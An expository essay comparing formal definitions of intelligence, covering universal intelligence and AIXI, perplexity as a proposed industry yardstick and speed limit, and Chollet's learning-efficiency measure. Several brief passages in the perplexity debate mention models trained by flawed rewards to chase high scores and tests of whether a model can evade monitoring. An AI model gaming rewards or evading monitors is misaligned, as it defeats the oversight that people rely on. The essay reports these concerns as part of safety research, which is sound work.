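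Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Later theorems show that an agent that is highly intelligent on one machine can still score poorly on another. Hutter, who invented AIXI, concludes with Leike that it is a relative theory of intelligence, in which an agent has a score only with respect to a particular reference machine.

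### Constants, natural machines and data

The standard reply is that the choice of machine matters only up to a constant. Any universal machine can run programs written for another by first loading an interpreter, a fixed program that translates between them. Complexities on two machines therefore differ by at most the length of an interpreter. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states the corresponding result for Solomonoff's prior, that the probabilities two machines assign to any sequence agree up to constant factors. Specialists therefore usually treat the choice as insignificant and prove only theorems that hold on every machine.

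This is a good reply for prediction, because a fixed number of extra errors stops mattering in a long enough sequence, and Leike and Hutter accept this. It helps very little with ranking agents. In the example with three environments, complexities differ by at most 4 bits between the machines, so weights differ by at most a factor of 16, yet the order still reverses. Since weights can shift by a factor of 16 in either direction, the order is guaranteed only if one agent's score is more than 256 times the other's.

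Gaps that large may not exist. Some simple world gives every agent the maximum reward whatever it does. If that world has a complexity of 10 bits, every agent scores between 1/1,024 and 1, so no agent can score more than 1,024 times as high as another. An interpreter between two practical programming languages takes far more than 10 bits, so the guarantee would never apply.

A more promising reply is that bad machines are contrived and a natural one would behave well. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and hope their results will help someone define a natural one. In the most serious attempt, in 2010, Markus Müller imagined a process in which universal machines simulate one another, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for the long-run share of time it would spend on each machine, but no stable shares exist.

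Another idea is to accept only machines with a short interpreter to and from some standard machine. The standard machine would still have to be chosen, and the rule seems too weak to exclude the dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed policy unless it expects a value below 0.001 from that policy needs only 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The interpreter in the other direction should also be short for a policy as simple as doing nothing, because its length depends mainly on the policy's complexity.

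Some researchers use data to choose among universal machines. Young's method spreads weight over all of them and shifts it towards those that predict a given dataset well, roughly as training does for a language model. Its average excess error falls to zero as the dataset grows. But Young also proves that any such mixture is equivalent to Solomonoff's prior on some single machine, so choosing the weights is the same as choosing a machine, and only the data make one choice better than another. In practice, the data come from the actual world. They also don't help an agent with a dogmatic prior, because the agent never makes the observations that would correct that prior.

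In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) accepts this dependence and uses a language model as the reference machine, aiming to tie the representations to human culture. Each program is a prompt, and its length is the number of bits that the model's probabilities assign to it. The phrase "the kings and queens of England" is then a short program for a long list. To make difficulty computable, Hernández-Orallo uses a measure by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.

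When a fairly small model served as the machine, twelve language models did worse on sequence puzzles that the measure rated as harder, with a rank correlation of −0.79. That is a good result for a test, since the ratings didn't rely on anyone having solved the puzzles. But it doesn't supply an independent definition, because the ratings depend on the information already built into the machine. For example, the list of English monarchs would be long and arbitrary to a mind that had never heard of England.

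### Approximating the score

No machine can calculate the universal intelligence score exactly. Calculating it requires finding shortest programs, which means ruling out all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell which of those run forever. Legg and Hutter compare their definition with the mathematical definition of randomness. A random infinite sequence has no regularity whatever, and no finite set of tests can establish that. But if mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This seems a fair defence of having an ideal that people can only approximate, though someone still has to choose the approximation.

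The easiest option is to shorten the list of worlds. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy efficiency of AI, calls the score practically uncomputable and replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. The new score can be computed, but a person has to write the list.

Legg and Veness kept closer to the original definition. They generated random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and treated each program as an environment. Random generation already produces long programs less often, so they could take an unweighted average of the rewards. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also ran each remaining program a second time with the sign of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

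Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds, they ranked in the expected order. The agent that acts at random came last with a score of zero, and the next lowest was a program that tracks each action's average reward but ignores its observations. Above them came several versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method, and then MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, in first place. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI did relatively worse because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order. The results were much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of reward and observation.

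They call the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the whole approach. Their main evidence that it is manageable is that the first machine they tried, BF, gave a sensible ranking of the agents. This is some evidence, but it comes from one machine and a handful of agents that anyone would have put in much the same order beforehand.

There are also doubts about what the test measures when it uses a very simple machine. Legg and Veness found that environments generated by programs about 30 symbols long looked incomprehensible. In related experiments by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, people did no better than simple Q-learning in small artificial worlds. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would score much above some learning programs, because human brains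 specialise in handling information from human senses.

Legg and Veness also considered the opposite extreme, writing that if people want agents that do well on real problems, the best complex reference machine would closely resemble the real world. Universal intelligence would then measure success in a simulation of reality. That might be a very useful test, but the weight given to each environment would come from the real world.

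### Rewards and the agent's place in the world

The only goal in the formula is reward. Legg and Hutter think this restricts the measure little, because an environment can reward winning a game, solving a puzzle or almost anything else. But the score then combines an agent's ability with its readiness to pursue whatever is rewarded. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that understands each environment as well as AIXI does but uses that knowledge to collect as little reward as possible. It gets the lowest score of all, although scoring that low is exactly as hard as scoring high. A capable agent that had its own purposes and ignored reward might score no better than a random one.

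The definition also has to specify where reward comes from. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the physical universe contains no rewards for particular agents, and that the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person. But if an agent controlled its own reward, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would separate the agent, the environment and a goal system that judges the state of the environment, but for simplicity they treat the goal system as part of the environment.

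The formula also places the agent outside the world it acts on. The agent sends out only actions and receives only observations and rewards, and its score doesn't depend on how long it thinks. Legg and Hutter defend leaving out thinking time because they don't regard efficiency as part of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They also accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. Leike and Hutter prove that such a table can score arbitrarily close to the maximum by storing AIXI's moves for enough early rounds.

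A real system runs on hardware that is part of its environment, and it shares that environment with other systems. AIXI can't represent this situation. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of them contains AIXI or another agent like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other universal agents. It also repeats the warning that a dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, so a more realistic setting doesn't remove the dependence on the prior.

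### Are simple worlds more likely?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments but reject giving simpler environments more weight. They say that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They add that scientists find both simple and complex things, since particles combine into galaxies and individuals into nations.

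The charge of vagueness applies only to the choice of machine, because program length on a given machine is exact. The other charge is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter could reply that some bias against complexity is unavoidable. There are infinitely many computable worlds and only finitely many with descriptions below any given length, so if the weights add up to at most 1, very complex worlds must on the whole get very little weight. This is correct, but it doesn't determine which worlds should get the most weight, and the ranking of A and B depended on that.

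Dominitz and Manski would start from decision theory instead. A decision-maker lists the possible states of the world and discards every *dominated* option, meaning one that another option matches in all states and beats in at least one. They say there may be reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options but no single best one. For agents facing all computable worlds, discarding dominated options eliminates none, because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is dominated there. For any agent and rival, one can construct a world that, from the point where they first act differently, gives the maximum reward for the agent's choice and nothing for the rival's. *Quantum AIXI* repeats the standard praise that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other agent dominates it, but the same is true of an agent that does nothing.

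Another objection is that a common scale for environments makes no sense. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, use the formula to illustrate what they call realism about intelligence, the view that intelligence is a single capacity on which all systems can be compared. The pluralists they describe point to desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have walked. This method suits a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where landmarks work better.

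A supporter of the score could agree, since an average allows different agents to do best in different environments. The pluralists' stronger point is that an average needs weights, and ants and forest animals would have reason to choose different ones. Pluralism also has a problem, as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, almost every surviving species qualifies and the word stops distinguishing anything.

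### How DeepMind uses the score

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, describes AGI and superintelligence in deliberately coarse terms. It uses the score to give these descriptions what it calls formal grounding, and states that this use "is not literal". The score provides a continuum from weak systems, through AGI and superintelligence, to AIXI, an endpoint that nobody can reach. According to the report, AGI and superintelligence don't need precise thresholds on such a continuum, as long as their scores are far apart.

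They compare AIXI with a neural network's design and training procedure rather than with a finished model, because AIXI is a method of learning. To compare it with a trained model, one must first give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialised method may do better on a particular benchmark, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones.

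This approach has four acknowledged shortcomings. AIXI and the score are incomputable, and brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains. AIXI is not in the class of environments it considers, although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is credited with addressing that problem. The average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for building systems useful in the real world. The choice of reference machine, which theorists often treat as irrelevant, may in practice be more than "a theoretical nuisance".

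To address the choice of machine, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the score to tasks of current and future human interest. They warn that a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, while a softer one would only give such tasks more weight. Both suggestions are sensible ways to build a useful system, but both take the weights from the actual world or from people. Elsewhere they write that preferring simpler worlds is not an arbitrary choice. That may be true, but their own concession shows that the choice of machine is arbitrary.

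The report assumes that superintelligence would score well above AGI, but this may not hold even if the score serves only as loose grounding. Nobody has estimated the score of a person, let alone of either kind of system. Deep Blue's low score shows how the assumption could fail. Mastering a complex world adds very little to the total, and most of what interests people, such as medicine or running a company, is probably complex when measured on a simple reference machine. A system could therefore outdo whole organisations at such work and score barely higher than a median person. Giving those tasks more weight would restore the expected order, but the order would then depend on human interests.

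## Intelligence as prediction and compression

The universal intelligence score averages over every computable world, and most of its problems come from how it weights them. A simpler approach is to collect data from the actual world and measure how well a system predicts the next piece of it. This requires no list of tasks or rewards. Legg and Hutter's theory already contains the idea, since AIXI predicts with a version of Solomonoff's prior and adds planning. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure of prediction as a yardstick for the whole AI industry.

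### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Suppose a weather station reports one of four kinds of weather each day, and someone wants to store the reports in as few bits as possible. Two bits a day are always enough, since two bits can label four things. But if half the days are sunny, a quarter cloudy, an eighth rainy and an eighth snowy, the labels 0, 10, 110 and 111 average only 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits a day. None of these labels is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends.

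Choosing the labels amounts to making a forecast. A label of n bits suits an outcome with probability 2^(−n), so giving sunshine the shortest label means predicting that sunshine is common. In a climate where all four kinds of weather are equally common, the same labels average 2.25 bits, compared with 2 bits if every label had the same length.

Real probabilities are rarely exact powers of one half, and arithmetic coding handles the general case. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next items in proportion to the probabilities a predictor gives them. The encoder keeps the part belonging to the item that actually came next, then divides that part in the same way for each following item. If the predictor gave the first three items probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the remaining interval is 1/64 wide, and about six bits are enough to specify a point inside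 it. To decompress the file, a computer runs the same predictor, gets the same divisions and reads off which items the point belongs to.

The compressed file is at most about two bits longer than −log₂ P, where P is the probability the predictor gave to the whole text. So a better predictor of a text is also a better compressor of it. The reverse also holds, because the lengths of a compressor's output can be converted into probabilities.

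Treating either prediction or compression as intelligence is a further step. The argument for this is that every regularity a predictor finds in the data shortens the compressed file, whatever the regularity is about. For example, the best way to predict the last line of a worked sum in a textbook is to do the sum, and knowing some law helps to predict legal judgments.

Hutter founded the Hutter Prize on this argument in 2006, offering 50,000 euros in prize money for compressing text from Wikipedia. In 2020 he raised the prize money to 500,000 euros and the length of the text to one gigabyte. The contest counts the size of the decompression program along with the compressed file, since otherwise an entrant could put the whole text in the program and submit an empty file. Each entry's total size is therefore an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the text.

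The same rule excludes large language models, because their stored parameters take up far more than a gigabyte. Their developers instead prevent cheating by testing on *held-out* data, which they keep out of training. A model can't have memorised this data, so nobody needs to count the model's size. This makes the test much more practical, but not quite equivalent to one that counts the size.

### Calculating perplexity

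A language model predicts text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Suppose it gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their average, 2 bits, is the *loss*, or log-perplexity. *Perplexity* is 2 raised to the loss, so here it is 2² = 4, which is equivalent on average to choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually use natural logarithms and raise *e* to the loss, which changes the size of the loss but not the perplexity.

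On most data, even the best possible predictor can't reach a perfect loss of 0. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a predictor that gives heads a probability of 80% before every toss has an average loss of 0.72 bits per toss, and no predictor can do better in the long run. A predictor that always says 50% averages 1 bit, and one that always says 99% averages about 1.34. The loss is therefore the sum of the randomness of the source and the distance between the predictor's probabilities and the correct ones, and only that distance depends on the predictor.

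### Pachocki's argument

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In Pachocki's simplified account, developers first build a large computer and use it for *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a very large, unstructured collection of data. They then apply prompting, further training on examples, and *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward when the model attempts tasks. These later steps draw out the model's latent abilities. New and surprising abilities come mainly from pretraining, so Pachocki thinks a measure of pretraining could serve as "a shared benchmark for general intelligence".

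The evidence comes from OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 reached about 0.91 and could reason productively in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The company had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

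These small differences in loss add up over a long text because loss is measured per token. A model at 0.76 would compress the test data into a file about 23% smaller than a model at 0.99. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to about 47%, and the better model gives a 100-token passage a probability roughly ten billion times higher.

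The test data is a fixed, held-out snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on its results, but concedes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they were trained on.

Pachocki prefers perplexity to benchmarks mainly because each benchmark is useful for only a limited range of models. Testing GPT-2 on most modern benchmarks would make little sense, and GPT-4 came close to the maximum score on those from GPT-2's time. Perplexity has tracked progress through all of these models. It also reflects better algorithms, which a count of computing power misses. This seems an advantage, since training compute can be hard to judge from outside. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports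 that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, well below outside estimates.

But OpenAI discovered the link between loss and ability afterwards. Pachocki stresses that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which level. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that nobody on Earth had predicted it. OpenAI learned what a loss of 0.76 meant by testing a model at that level on mathematics problems. The loss is computed from data alone, but interpreting it as a level of intelligence depends on results from tasks.

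Mowshowitz points out that pretraining barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that reason before answering. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the loss curve as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve, which fits the recent part of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

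### Four limits that Pachocki concedes

Pachocki lists four problems with using perplexity as a shared measure, and they matter at least as much for defining intelligence as for industry standards.

Companies can't easily compare their scores, because they train and test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it probability 1/16, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each 1/4. Both give the word the same probability and would use 4 bits to encode it, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second a perplexity of 4. Mint's *Explained* therefore limits comparisons to models tested on the same data and divided into tokens the same way. Dividing the total number of bits by the number of characters would remove the token problem, but the score would still depend on the choice of text.

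Perplexity also doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. Every token counts equally, although a few may matter far more than the rest. If a 1,000-token solution takes about 1,100 bits to encode, raising the probability of the final number from 1% to 100% saves fewer than 7 bits, or about 0.6% of the total. A model could lose as much by being slightly worse at guessing which of two synonyms the writer would use. A good predictor of human text must also predict human mistakes. If most people who write about a question get it wrong, the best predictor gives the wrong answer a high probability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy.

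Pachocki replies that lowering perplexity leads to new abilities, even though low perplexity isn't itself an ability. This is well supported for the models so far, but it makes perplexity a sign of intelligence rather than a definition of it.

The measure leaves out advances made after pretraining. Pachocki's example is the *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. It drastically increases the model's abilities but doesn't reduce its perplexity.

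Nobody knows the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on the data. For the biased coin, the floor of 0.72 bits follows from the coin's true probability, but nobody knows the equivalent probabilities for a company's software. If the floor is 0.60, OpenAI had closed about three fifths of the gap between GPT-3.5 and perfect prediction when it reached 0.76. If the floor is 0.70, it had closed about four fifths, and the lower part of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities is unreachable. Pachocki also says that near the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If that's right, perplexity can at best rank models, not measure how much more intelligent one is than another.

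### A limit relative to people

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published a proposal based on the same measure, dated 30 November 2026 in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI asks for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares human aims, could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A second principle would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

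Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations. They would focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the models. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki's essay does not set a first limit or a date.

The comparison with IQ is misleading in one respect, because IQ scores are defined relative to human performance and a log-perplexity of 0.76 is not. Log-perplexity can show that one model predicts the company's code better than another, but a limit on intelligence "relative to people" also requires a human level for comparison.

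Researchers could in principle measure how well people predict code. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess English text letter by letter, and estimated from their guesses that it carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. OpenAI could ask its programmers to guess its code in the same way. But this would be a poor human baseline, because a programmer may be excellent at designing software and very bad at estimating how likely a colleague was to name a variable "count" instead of "total". Beating people at this kind of prediction is a real achievement, but few would call it superhuman general intelligence.

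### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to basing a limit on loss, mainly because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

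IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* compares the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than both but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

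These figures show that pretraining loss doesn't reliably rank finished systems, but they don't refute Pachocki's narrower claim. GPT-4.5 didn't go through the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3, so GPT-4o is the fairer comparison. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Someone could therefore argue that loss measures a model's intelligence and that later training only determines how much of it the model uses. On that view, GPT-4o and o3 are about equally intelligent, but o3 uses more of its intelligence.

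That defence is hard to sustain for reinforcement learning in general. The self-taught chess program became strong without any data to predict or latent skill to draw out. The reasoning models did start with a strong predictor, but we would need experiments to find out how much of their improvement was already latent in it, because the loss doesn't measure that. If latent ability means anything later training could bring out, almost any large network has a great deal of it.

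Kaplan also invoked Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Under a limit, a company would want its loss to look high. A footnote in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, though it may be extremely capable. A limit could also push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan regards this as potentially less safe because flawed rewards can train a model to pursue a high score.

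Kaplan would replace the single number with several measures, including a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. These would probably make better safety rules, but they would be a worse independent definition because a capability index depends on people's choice of benchmarks and a record of faster research is a real-world result.

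### Capability at a fixed perplexity

Kaplan's comparison covers a handful of models from two companies. Ivanov studied a wider set of 19 *open-weight* reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download and test. They were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each pretrained model's perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous data written after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokens. Ivanov then fitted a formula that predicted each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its log-perplexity and release date.

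The formula accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores. According to the formula, scores rise by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, while the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is about 52% of the second, with a wide 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov infers that if the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

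As Ivanov says, it is doubtful that this would carry over to companies working under a cap. None in the sample were, and a company that couldn't improve its pretraining would presumably put more money and people into everything else. The release date also stands for more than better reinforcement learning, since it includes anything else that improved with time and doesn't show up in the loss. Still, the study is a useful check on both sides of the argument. Roughly half of the improvement in these models happened without any gain in prediction, which is too much to dismiss as a few odd cases, and the other half went with better prediction.

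### What the test data decides

Perplexity requires no list of tasks, and anyone with the model and the data can calculate it, which is not true of the universal intelligence score. But perplexity depends on the choice of data, much as the universal score depends on the weights given to different worlds, and changing the data can reverse the ranking of two models.

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.8 on code and 2.4 on poetry, and model B has 0.9 on code and 2.2 on poetry. On a test that is 80% code and 20% poetry, A averages 1.12 and B averages 1.16, so A does better. On a test that is half code and half poetry, A averages 1.6 and B averages 1.55, so B does better.

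Ord raised a version of this worry about OpenAI's curve, because companies have recently trained their models with more emphasis on code. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference in practice. The perplexities on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the 52% barely changed when one mixture replaced another, though individual datasets agreed less consistently. This is good evidence that the choice of text doesn't matter much among today's language models, but those models were all built in much the same way from much the same human writing. A system that had learned only from something such as radio signals or the movements of animals would do terribly on every mixture, however intelligent it was.

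Human writing also contains much of what its authors learned by acting in the world, so a model's low loss can be partly due to other people's experiments. The loss is meaningful only if the data comes from the actual world. No model can reach a low loss on random noise, and predicting the output of a trivial program takes no intelligence. OpenAI's code is a good test because capable people wrote it to solve real problems.

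Testing on every computable sequence at once would remove this dependence on the choice of data, but it would bring back Solomonoff's prior, which depends on the choice of a reference machine. Using a fixed set of human data is probably better for comparing language models, but the resulting definition still depends on which data is chosen.

Held-out loss also doesn't reflect what a system needed to reach its score. If two models both reached a loss of 0.76, they would count as equally intelligent even if one had trained on a thousand times as much text. The Hutter Prize counts program size against entrants, but it doesn't measure how much data they had to learn from either.

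## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Some researchers think that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, that is, how little it needs to learn them, and that the skills it already has are only the result. The best-known version of this view is in *On the Measure of Intelligence* by the computer scientist François Chollet (2019). Chollet starts from two old descriptions of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1968 that AI is about getting machines to do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, another founder, stressed tasks that a machine has never seen and that nobody has prepared it for. Chollet thinks researchers have followed Minsky for too long.

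A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. But a machine can play well without any general ability to learn, because its programmers can write in the strategy or supply an enormous number of games. Chollet imagines a program that stores a good response to every situation it has met, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game without getting any better at learning.

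OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found, within days, ways to beat it reliably. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

### The parts of Chollet's definition

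Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how much the tasks require beyond that experience.

Chollet separates the system that learns from the *skill program* it produces. After the practice period, a tester freezes the skill program and tries it on new situations. *Skill* is the program's average score, and a task counts as solved if that score is above the task's threshold. A chess engine, for example, is the product of a training procedure that might be intelligent, but Chollet thinks such a program is itself no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

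The *scope* is the set of tasks that count. Each task has a weight that reflects how much people value skill at it, and Chollet acknowledges that these weights are subjective. Someone measuring human-like intelligence would give no weight to tasks irrelevant to human life.

He measures the other three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity. For example, the shortest program that solves a task to the required standard might be 1,000 bits long.

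*Priors* here means everything relevant that the system knows before it practises, not only its weights on possible worlds, measured as a fraction of the solution. A system whose starting state supplies 200 of the solution's 1,000 bits has priors of 0.2. Irrelevant knowledge is barely penalised, such as a chess learner's knowledge of birds.

*Experience* is the relevant information in each round of practice that the system hasn't yet absorbed, summed over all rounds and divided by the same 1,000 bits. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in ten rounds and a slow learner needs a hundred, the last ninety rounds add only to the slow learner's experience.

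*Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of the solution still missing, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly during practice. In an example from Chollet, the practice data are two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The very simple rule "true if above zero" fits both. If −0.1 is also "true", that rule fails, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. When the simplest rule from practice keeps working, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing to intelligence.

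Each task in the scope contributes roughly

value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions. The full formula also multiplies by the probability that practice succeeds, so a learner that reaches the threshold only half the time gets about half the credit.

### A hundred games and a million

If several systems learn a new board game to the same standard, they would get the same score on a test of skill. In the table, value and skill are both 1, the solution is 1,000 bits long, and each game gives the system an average of 8 bits of relevant information that it hasn't yet learned.

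| System | Games | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8,000 | 0.00006 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.061 |
| D | 100 | 0.05 at most | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.029 at most |

A scores about 8,000 times as high as B. The true gap would probably be larger, because little in the test would be new to B after a million games, which lowers the test's difficulty for B and therefore B's score.

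D also needed only 100 games, but its designers had built in 950 of the 1,000 bits. This raises D's priors and lowers the task's difficulty for D, which lacked only 50 bits at the start. C therefore counts as about twice as intelligent as D, although C needed ten times as many games. Chollet wants this result, because most of D's skill came from its designers.

Like the universal intelligence score, these scores are incomputable and depend on the reference machine. For a 1,000-bit solution, switching to a machine that adds or removes several hundred bits could change every fraction in the table. Chollet wants the formula to give researchers a better target than skill at particular games, and doesn't present it as the one true definition.

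### Adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources

The AI researcher Pei Wang also puts learning first. His definition, quoted in Xu's *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024), treats intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has too little knowledge and too few resources. Xu adopts a looser version in which resources need only be limited, and takes it as an axiom that a system that can't learn isn't intelligent. By this standard, a calculator isn't intelligent, and neither is a program that solves hard problems by trying every possibility. A typical machine-learning system is intelligent during training but not after its developers freeze it for use.

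Chollet and Wang agree that a fixed skill isn't intelligence, but Wang also makes scarce resources part of his definition. AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's theory, needs unlimited computation, so it wouldn't qualify as intelligent under Wang's definition or even Xu's. Chollet's formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information, though he mentions that others could add efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk. Legg and Hutter saw no reason to include efficiency in their definition.

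Wang's definition is more independent than Chollet's because it needs no list of tasks and no human yardstick. But it describes what intelligence is without measuring how much of it a system has. If two systems both adapt under scarcity and each does better in a different environment, the definition doesn't rank them. Xu leaves further disagreements to an unspecified set of "principles" that an intelligent system must satisfy, and says the real controversy lies there.

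### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Along with his definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and some puzzles are kept private from developers, which limits how much relevant experience a test-taker can have beforehand. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

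Chollet controls for priors by listing them, using Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what infants assume before anyone teaches them. Infants expect objects to hold together and persist, expect some objects to pursue goals, and have a basic sense of small numbers and geometry. The puzzles avoid language and other learned symbols, even arrows.

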